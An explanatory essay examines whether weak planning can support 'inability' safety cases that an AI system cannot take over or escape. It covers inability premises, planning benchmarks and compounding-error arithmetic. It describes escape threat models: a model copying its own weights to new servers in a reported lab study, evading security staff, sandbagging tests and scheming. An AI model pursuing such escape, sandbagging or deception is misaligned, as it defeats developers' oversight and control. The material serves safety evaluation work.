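# Weak Planning as a Ground for Arguing That an AI System Cannot Take Over or Escape

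## Safety cases, inability arguments and the meanings of planning

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried and nobody tried to stop it. Weak planning is one ground for such an argument. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have often done poorly on tests that require a workable sequence of actions, and seizing power from people or escaping a developer's control seems to require good planning. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what an inability argument requires and on which of several different abilities "planning" refers to.

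### Where safety cases come from

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice developed in British industrial regulation. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) traces it to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which required every nuclear plant to hold a licence; one standard licence condition is an adequate safety case. Chemical plants came under similar rules after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. Offshore oil followed after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and the 1992 regulations put some of his main recommendations into law (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). In all these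 schemes, the operator writes the case because the operator creates the risk and knows the plant best. An independent regulator challenges the case and can forbid the activity.

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a lack of evidence of danger is not enough to make a case. Its illustrative sketch concerns a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and the supporting argument is that the system is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries.

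Some safety engineers dislike how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. AI safety cases tend to rest on the developer having looked for problems before release and found none. The complaint applies most strongly to inability arguments, which rely mainly on tests of a finished model.

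### Inability and its neighbours

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual classification of four kinds of argument, and illustrates them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, which for an AI system means monitoring, isolation and other restrictions. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is not someone who steals, and the matching claim about an AI system is that it behaves as its developers intend although it could do great harm. In a deference argument, the head of the security service, who is reliable, says the diamond is secure. The adviser in the paper's version is itself an AI system with a proven record of sound judgement.

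They expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful. The distinction between inability and control matters most for what follows. If a system would fail only because someone would catch it, the argument for its safety is a control argument, and it no longer holds if the monitoring stops. An inability argument has to hold even for a system running on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

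Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure of six claims. One of their examples, the fear that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own, shows how the claims fit together.

1. A red team, meaning people who take the attacker's side, has identified the strategies that the system or its users could pursue if the system were under no restrictions. In the example, the system earns money and copies itself across the internet until it commands serious resources.
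2. The red team has designed proxy tasks: safe test tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Here the task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, through a web browser.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it for them, that is, train it further, for instance on demonstrations by people.
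4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period for which the safety case covers its use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users, and with the system itself, at finding strategies.

Showing that a system lacks an ability is hard mainly because a failed test may mean only that the tester asked badly, whereas a success proves the ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, by prompting, fine-tuning, tools or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and the best that could be drawn out. Clymer and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on human demonstrations, because training by reward only strengthens what a model already tries. They concede that nobody understands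 well when fine-tuning on demonstrations works. A capable enough model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A system can become more capable during its deployment window because people keep inventing better scaffolds after a model's release. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback or a division of labour. No red team will find the best scaffold for a task, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, a visible gap between what the system can do and what the dangerous strategy needs. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for the same purpose. It allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

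Planning appears by name in only one place in this structure. An AI system might devise a strategy that the red team never considered, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could test the system's planning ability to argue that this is unlikely. Weak planning would then be evidence that the system won't come up with a strategy missing from the red team's list, but other tests would still have to address every strategy on the list.

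The bolder argument from weak planning, that no strategy could succeed, is harder to support because it works only if every strategy needs the missing ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a parallel point about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a developer did not intend. It reports surprise at an argument that scheming cannot do harm without stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), since the argument did not prove that all risk pathways require them. The complete safety case closed this gap by examining each pathway separately and adding controls.

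Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments based on capability tests as strong in practicality and in the confidence they could give, but weak in how far they extend to more powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute works through the case of cyberattacks in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It notes that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument, and that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

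### Takeover and escape

Takeover here means that AI systems gain control over people or institutions and people cannot take that control back. This definition is close to the one in Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. It excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where people slowly lose influence in a world that has become too complex for them to steer.

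Escape means that a system copies itself, or continues to operate, outside its developer's control. Escape and takeover can each occur without the other. A copy of a model that pays for a rented server by doing small online jobs has escaped, but it may be no nearer to controlling anyone. A system that never left its developer's computers could in principle take over if enough institutions acted on its instructions. A pathway is a specified sequence of events that leads to one of these outcomes. Because the outcomes differ so much in scale, a finding that rules out one pathway may not rule out others.

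In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) discuss takeover and escape under "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They judged in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably do everything needed to replicate in the real world, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

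### Four abilities that go by the name of planning

Bengio and colleagues' list of abilities relevant to loss of control has an entry for developing and executing plans and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles. That entry covers more than one ability, and "the model is bad at planning" can mean at least four things.

**Plan generation** is producing a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a given goal. A typical exercise is to list the moves that put a stack of labelled blocks into a new order, one block at a time, when the rules are fixed and nothing moves unless the planner moves it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studies this ability with questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of connected facts. The experimenters supplied a part of the database that was sure to contain a valid route and varied only the method of choosing a route. When the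 model reasoned one step at a time, taking the link that looked best, it tended to go wrong early and could rarely recover, and its accuracy fell quickly as the routes grew longer.

**Long-horizon execution** means carrying out a task of many steps while keeping track of the goal and recovering from errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated it from plan generation by supplying the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Each turn required only a lookup and an addition. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

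A system can have a perfect plan and still fail, because errors accumulate as it carries the plan out. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never corrects one. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, and its chance of finishing drops to a chosen level *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. Real models do not fit these assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that most models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in their context, though models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoid this.

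A model can also execute a plan well without having shown that it can devise one. When allowed to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the same task in a single turn. The experimenters supplied the plan, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have devised a plan of even twenty steps.

Weak planning and weak execution look alike from the outside because the task fails either way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) separates the two when it classifies agents' errors. In a sub-plan error, the agent understands the objective but breaks it into the wrong steps or orders them badly. In an action-level error, the plan is suitable but the agent types a faulty command.

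The most widely used measure of long tasks, the time horizon, does not separate the ability to find a plan from the ability to carry it out. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has charted it for software engineering. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not measure how long the model itself can keep running. The tasks generally require both abilities, so a short horizon could come from a weakness in either.

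**Strategic planning** is planning in an open world against people who may notice and respond. For example, a system trying to copy its weights out of a company's network has to guess which transfers the security staff check, what would make them suspicious and what they would do next, and it needs a fallback in case a guess is wrong. A satellite navigation program that finds the best route through thousands of junctions would be useless for this, while a practised fraudster who can keep a deception going for months might do badly on a puzzle with twenty blocks. Block-stacking scores, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence about this ability.

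**Hidden planning** is planning that a model does in its internal computation, without written reasoning that others can read. A model would be doing this on a small scale if it chose the rhyme for the end of a line of verse before writing the line's first word. Models can be much weaker without written reasoning. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a large model, failed at as few as four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version that reasons in writing first, managed more than 100. The task tests execution, so the result bears on hidden planning only indirectly, but it shows how much a model's competence can depend on written reasoning.

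A model that can plan only by writing out its reasoning is still able to plan. Its safety depends on someone reading that reasoning and on the reasoning reflecting what the model is really doing. Clymer and colleagues therefore place arguments from externalised reasoning under control and trustworthiness rather than inability.

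## The argument from weak planning, premise by premise

Benchmarks can show that a model plans badly, but concluding that it cannot take over or escape requires five more premises. Anthropic has used a version of this argument (see *How AI developers have used the argument in their risk reports*). The full argument runs as follows.

1. The system does badly on planning tests.
2. The tests measure the kind of planning that matters for takeover or escape.
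3. Every open pathway to takeover or escape needs more planning ability than the system has shown.
4. The tests drew out nearly the best performance the system can give.
5. No scaffold, tool, person or other AI agent will supply the planning that the system lacks.
6. All of this stays true while the system is in use.

Therefore the system could not take over or escape, even if it tried and nobody tried to stop it.

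A pathway is open if nothing about the system's setting already rules it out. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection has no open pathway that begins with sending a copy of itself elsewhere.

### Why premises 2 to 6 must all hold

If premise 1 is false, the argument does not apply, though the system might be harmless for some other reason. For each remaining premise, it is easy to describe a dangerous system that satisfies all the others.

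A model that can't restack twenty blocks might still be good at guessing which emails a security team will ignore, in which case the tests measured the wrong skill (see *What planning tests have found and what they measure*). A model that can't carry out a plan of several hundred steps might still escape if an administrator left a password in a file, which would reduce the task to six steps (*Whether takeover or escape needs long planning*). A model might have failed a planning test only because the testers made it answer without written reasoning, or because it underperformed on purpose (*Why a failed planning test may not show inability*). Someone who wants the model to escape could write the plan for it (*How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*). A correct finding of weak planning may be wrong within months if the developer trains the model further (*How long a finding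 of weak planning stays valid*).

The premises fit together as a rough inequality:

measured ability + elicitation gap + outside help + later gains < ability that the easiest open pathway needs

The margin of safety is the right-hand side minus the measured ability, so it has to exceed the other three terms combined. The inequality requires Premise 2, which puts test scores and the demands of a pathway on one scale. This is a strong assumption about an ability with at least four forms. The right-hand side depends only on the easiest pathway, so proving that most pathways are very hard does not help.

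A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of premises 2 to 6 and treats them as independent should be about 59% sure that all five hold. The system may be safe even if one premise is false, for example because it has no money, but then weak planning isn't the reason. A 41% chance that the argument fails is far above the one-in-ten-million target in the chatbot sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

### Carrying out a plan and thinking of one

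The six premises use weak planning directly, to argue that the system cannot carry out the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest using it indirectly, to argue only that the system is unlikely to devise a strategy that the red team missed.

The indirect role requires less of the evidence. It doesn't need every pathway to require good planning, because other tests cover the pathways on the red team's list, and evaluators compare the system's planning with the red team's instead of with an unknown threshold. It still needs relevant tests and good elicitation. Users can also undermine it by supplying the missing strategy, and a system could arrive at an unlisted strategy without planning to, by taking one small advantage after another.

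The direct and indirect roles call for different tests. Poor long-horizon execution is useful evidence about the direct role, because a system that loses track after fifty steps won't finish a plan of five hundred. But it is almost no evidence about whether the system could think of the plan. For the indirect role, a developer has to test plan generation and strategic planning, because a model that plans well but executes badly could still pass its plan to a person or another system.

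### What any inability argument assumes

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how evaluators use test results to argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability. They draw a graph of the abilities that could lead to harm and how these depend on one another. They then choose tasks that measure those abilities, test the system on them, and combine the results into a probability that the system has the dangerous ability. Evaluators often leave some of these steps implicit. The procedure relies on four assumptions.

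**Capability set completeness** means that the graph contains every ability that could let the system cause harm. The argument from weak planning also needs every route to harm in the graph to pass through planning, which is unusual. If the graph omits even one route that bypasses planning, premise 3 is false. Balesni and colleagues say that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that such a graph is complete.

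**Task suite completeness**, which is half of premise 2, means that the tests cover every ability in the graph, or that failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones. A developer who has tested only block puzzles must show that poor plan generation predicts poor strategic planning.

**Task suite relevance**, the other half of premise 2, means that the tasks are realistic enough for test performance to predict behaviour in deployment. Long tasks complicate this, because an agent can fail one without having a planning problem. In an example from *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), an agent that gets each of four independent repairs right 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time, even though it has no special weakness at long tasks.

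**Sufficient elicitation** is premise 4. Balesni and colleagues think it probably requires state-of-the-art scaffolding, repeatedly finding and fixing the system's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible. Testing with good scaffolds also covers part of premise 5, but not the part about people, because the threat they consider is an AI system acting as the main culprit. Premise 6 has no entry of its own among the four and comes in only through their suggestion that evaluators might extrapolate from past improvements in elicitation.

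Their main subject is scheming, and they split its risk into three factors: the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Weak planning might lower the first factor, since they describe scheming as involving complex, multi-step plans, and it might also lower the third. A developer who uses the same planning tests for both should not count them as two safeguards, because the third factor applies only if the system is scheming, and in that case the test results were already wrong.

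An argument based on a model's inability to scheme also has to rule out harm that doesn't involve scheming. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person might fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could not have devised itself.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The argument from weak planning is strongest when it rests on arithmetic. If errors are independent and never corrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of completing a 500-step plan and about a 0.004% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan. This calculation does not depend on what the steps are. But it does not rule out short pathways, since the same system completes a 20-step plan about 82% of the time.

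Sinha and colleagues trace the simplifying assumptions to a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They draw a more optimistic lesson from the same formula, which is that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 500 steps from 0.7% to about 61%.

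Results on real tasks give the pessimistic reading some support. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering and related fields. He fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. He left open whether the pattern extends beyond METR's tasks.

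On this model, a system with a one-hour horizon completes a forty-hour task about once in a trillion attempts. Other curves fit the data about as well and give very different estimates, so a safety case that used this number would depend on the choice of curve.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which is below 1 when the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

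*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the chain of subtasks and treats a task's length much like the strength of a chess opponent. If the model's strength equals its horizon *h* and the task's strength equals its length *t*, the model completes the task with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*).

| Assumed curve | Chance of completing a task *x* times as long as the 50% horizon | Chance at 40 times the horizon |
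|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2^(−*x*) | about 1 in a trillion |
| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 2^(−*x*^0.6) | about 1 in 570 |
| Length as an opponent's strength | 1/(1 + *x*) | 1 in 41 |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives some reason to doubt the first row. It reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter, while the other two curves give about seven times and exactly four. These figures don't settle how often models succeed on tasks far beyond the horizon, which is what a safety argument depends on.

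*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why a falling failure rate doesn't imply that agents get better as a task goes on. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, and an average over easy and hard tasks declines more slowly than any single constant-rate curve would suggest. A shallow enough curve of METR's kind is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

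Repeated runs of the same task carry more information. Zhao's analysis of them found no evidence of a falling rate within tasks, and it pointed to a rising rate for five leading models in METR's older data. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer data they change with how METR obtained the human times. For a safety case, the variation between tasks is the bigger problem. The easiest pathway might be easy for its length, in which case an average over all tasks would understate the danger.

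### When errors are not independent

The step-by-step calculation also assumes that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of the next. *Benchmarking the Residual* reports a comparison in which agents worked through chains of software bugs. On average, they fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct codebase, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

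*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 episodes that success can fall faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. Averaged across all ten models, however, success fell more slowly than independent errors would predict. It dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation applied to the average would give about 34%.

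Dependence between errors can make a long plan far more likely to succeed. Suppose a system is 98% accurate per step in half of its runs and makes no errors in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 500 steps about half the time, instead of the 0.7% of the time expected if errors were independent.

That example is extreme, but real agents show some of the same pattern. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim, because the danger comes from the runs in which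 the agent succeeds.

### Noticing mistakes and trying again

People finish long projects despite constant small errors because they notice and fix most of them. Suppose the system with 99% accuracy notices 90% of its errors and retries each of those steps once. A step now fails for good only if the system misses the error or the retry also fails, which happens about 0.11% of the time. The chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 58%. That chance is about 8% if the system notices only half of its errors, and about 91% if it notices 99%.

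So much depends on how many errors an agent notices. METR's paper found that later models were markedly better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, though they still struggled when feedback was unclear. Similarly, *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they tended to drop steps when no error message prompted them. This supports the safety argument where secrecy matters, because a system trying to escape gets no error message when a security analyst flags its login.

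Dividing up the work can also help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing such a task without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible steps, so that an agent could focus on one at a time. Poor performance on long tasks done in one piece therefore doesn't establish what the same model can do inside a scaffold.

Even a system that never corrects an error can start over. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success, at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds about 86% of the time. A safety case that gives only the chance for a single attempt omits the effect of repeated attempts.

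Real attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the independence assumption behind METR's standard fit "certainly wrong". In METR's data, the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% that independence would predict. If a system fails for the same reason each time, more attempts help it little. Suppose the 0.7% average comes from a system that has a one-in-three chance per attempt in 2% of situations and no chance in the rest. Then the chance that at least one of 300 attempts at the same job succeeds is only about 2%.

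*LEAD* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a model that consistently gets one step wrong cannot finish the task, even by taking a majority vote over many tries. This supports the safety argument only if nobody helps the model, because one person could do the step it always gets wrong.

An AI system may get no further attempts once somebody notices a failure. Balesni and colleagues expect that AI systems will mostly be unable to learn by trial and error, because people will probably catch failed attempts to get around control measures. They add that some attempts could go unnoticed for a long time, for instance if suspicious behaviour triggers a temporary switch to a weaker model but no human investigation.

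If each failed attempt has even a 5% chance of ending the series, the chance that any attempt succeeds falls from 86% to about 12%. But if that 5% comes from the developer's monitoring, the argument becomes a control argument. An inability argument can count only failures that end the series by themselves, as when a system spends all its money on a server that doesn't work. Catching one failure also doesn't stop attempts already under way, and a system with many running copies can make several attempts at once.

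## What planning tests have found and what they measure

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the model and the test. Until late 2024, large language models did badly even on small planning puzzles, and some researchers concluded that they could not plan at all. The best models of 2026 solve about as many formal planning tasks as specialised planning software, though they still fail many problems of other kinds. Premise 2 has weaker support, because none of these tests involves an opponent.

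### A planning task in miniature

A formal planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, with rules that fix when each action is possible and what it changes. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand moves labelled blocks around a table. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing sits on it. Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

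1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of the moves matters because the hand can't lift B with A on top. A planner that puts A on B as soon as it has moved C will have to take A off again. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to 501 with five and nearly 59 million with ten.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. An ordinary computer program called a validator can do it, so nobody has to judge whether the plan sounds sensible. The validator goes through the actions in order, confirms that the rules allow each one and updates the state. It would reject a plan that began with "pick up A", because C is still on A. If the rules allow every action, it checks whether the final state meets the goal. Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition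 Language (PDDL), so the same validator also works for other problems, such as delivering packages by truck between connected cities.

### Why researchers concluded that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built a widely used test of this kind, *PlanBench* (2022). The group has run successive models on one part of it, a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of them, or 35%.

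The group then renamed the actions and properties without changing the logic. In "Mystery Blocksworld", "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and a block on the table had the property "planet". Renaming doesn't affect planning software, which ignores what names mean. GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 1, and to 0 when random strings replaced the names.

Better models got similar results. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten of them. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems but no more than 3.5% of the renamed ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when the prompt included a dictionary that translated the strange names back.

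The group inferred from results like these that the models were retrieving plans rather than making them. They thought a model could imitate the many texts it had seen about stacking blocks, but had no procedure that carried over to unfamiliar words. Kambhampati argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that better scores after fine-tuning don't refute this, because the training may only convert planning problems into retrieval from memory. He also cited studies from his laboratory in which models did worse when they checked their own plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) concludes that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for other software to check (see *How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*).

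Even if models retrieve plans from their training text rather than devise new ones, this would support a safety case only for pathways to takeover or escape that are unlike anything in that text. A retrieved plan works as well as an original one when the situation is familiar, and published accounts of computer break-ins give a model plenty to retrieve.

The conclusion became harder to defend in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random names. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) adds a second domain with more possible moves at each step. There, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems and 52% of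 the renamed versions.

o1-preview was poor at noticing that a goal was impossible. On 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals, Valmeekam and colleagues found that it correctly called 27% unsolvable and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. For safety this weakness could cut either way. A system that can't tell a hopeless plan from a good one will probably waste its chances, but it is also more likely to try something reckless.

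### How the best models caught up with planning software

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reported a reversal, first in November 2025 and then with newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. The tasks are far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans that can exceed 1,000 steps. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran three classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan, for up to 30 minutes per task.

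These are the numbers of tasks that each system solved out of 360:

| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
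| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best planner, and with a single attempt at each task, some of that lead could be luck. The gap between old and new models is far too large for luck to explain. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, though the versions in the table are less than four months apart. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, reasons at length before answering, so the jump probably comes more from a different kind of training than from four months of steady progress.

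Scrambling the names reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total by only 14 tasks, whereas it had reduced GPT-4's to nothing. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often identified the domain from the structure alone. It regularly did so in four of the eight domains, where its total fell from 104 to 97, and never in the other four, where its total fell from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, the total should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only retrieve plans associated with familiar words.

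Several of the valid plans ran past 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a lift that carries passengers between floors. A model that was right 99% of the time on each step, with independent errors, would have about a one in 35 million chance of getting all 1,729 right. But long plans can be repetitive. A lift that takes passengers one at a time repeats the same four actions for each: go to a floor, let the passenger in, go to another floor, let the passenger out. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method always works, and it requires keeping careful track of the blocks but hardly any search.

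The models still trail in half of the domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, which require coordinating several planetary rovers, while the best planner solved 34. The best planner also solved more lift tasks (45 to 36), delivery tasks (33 to 30) and Sokoban tasks (22 to 15). Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, is the most interesting of these for a safety case because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner, and an escape attempt can also involve irreversible mistakes. But even the best planner solved fewer than half of the Sokoban tasks, so Gemini's low score may only mean that the tasks are hard.

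Planning with a language model also takes much more hardware and money than classical planning. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview cost them $42.12 per 100 problems, while a free planner could solve each one in about a quarter of a second. This difference does little to support an inability argument, which can't assume that computing power is scarce. Classical planners' decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan also does little to support it, since a system trying to escape can use any plan that works.

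So for plan generation, premise 1 is false of the strongest models on the kind of test that once supported it.

### Planning problems that models still get wrong

A developer who wants evidence of weak planning can still find some. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. In January 2026 they reported that DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini struggled with corridors that took more than 25 to 30 moves and failed completely in much longer ones. (Their description of the method lists GPT-5, but their results are for GPT-5-mini.)

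Monti and colleagues trace this failure mainly to miscounting the squares, which the prompt shows as rows of symbols. Choosing actions has little to do with it, since there is only one sensible action. In some runs, the model also repeated the same reasoning until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. GPT-5-mini did only modestly better with access to a classical planner, because it often gave the planner a corridor of the wrong length. GPT-5 solved 15 of the far more complicated Sokoban tasks in the set by Corrêa and colleagues, perhaps partly because a PDDL file names the squares, so the model doesn't have to count them. Monti and colleagues treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check and warn that results may not transfer to richer planning problems. Researchers have had a similar dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper about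 models failing at puzzles (see *Why a failed planning test may not show inability*).

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) found a weakness that is harder to dismiss. Its 467 test problems resemble office work, such as staff rosters, hiring plans, power supply schedules and emergency response, and each has a checklist of requirements. The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92.35% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63.17% of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the classical planners, met all of them in 53.25%. On problems with 15 or more requirements, the share fully solved fell to 40% for GPT-5.4 and 20% for Gemini.

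The gap between 92% and 63% may only reflect separate errors on individual requirements, though Zhao and colleagues read it as a failure to combine locally correct decisions into a consistent plan. If a model meets each requirement 92.35% of the time and its errors are independent, it will meet all of a list of six about 62% of the time and all of a list of 15 about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than this on the long lists. The types of error also support this explanation, since about two thirds of its failures were wrong calculations or assignments and only 11% came from losing track of a changing solution. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking, so some of the failures may be marking errors, which a PDDL validator would not make.

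Training can also reduce the weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 300 of their problems, rewarding it for meeting the requirements. The share of problems it solved completely on TravelPlanner, a separate trip-planning test, rose from 28.85% to 46.86%. A safety case that relied on the lower figure would have been out of date after this modest amount of training.

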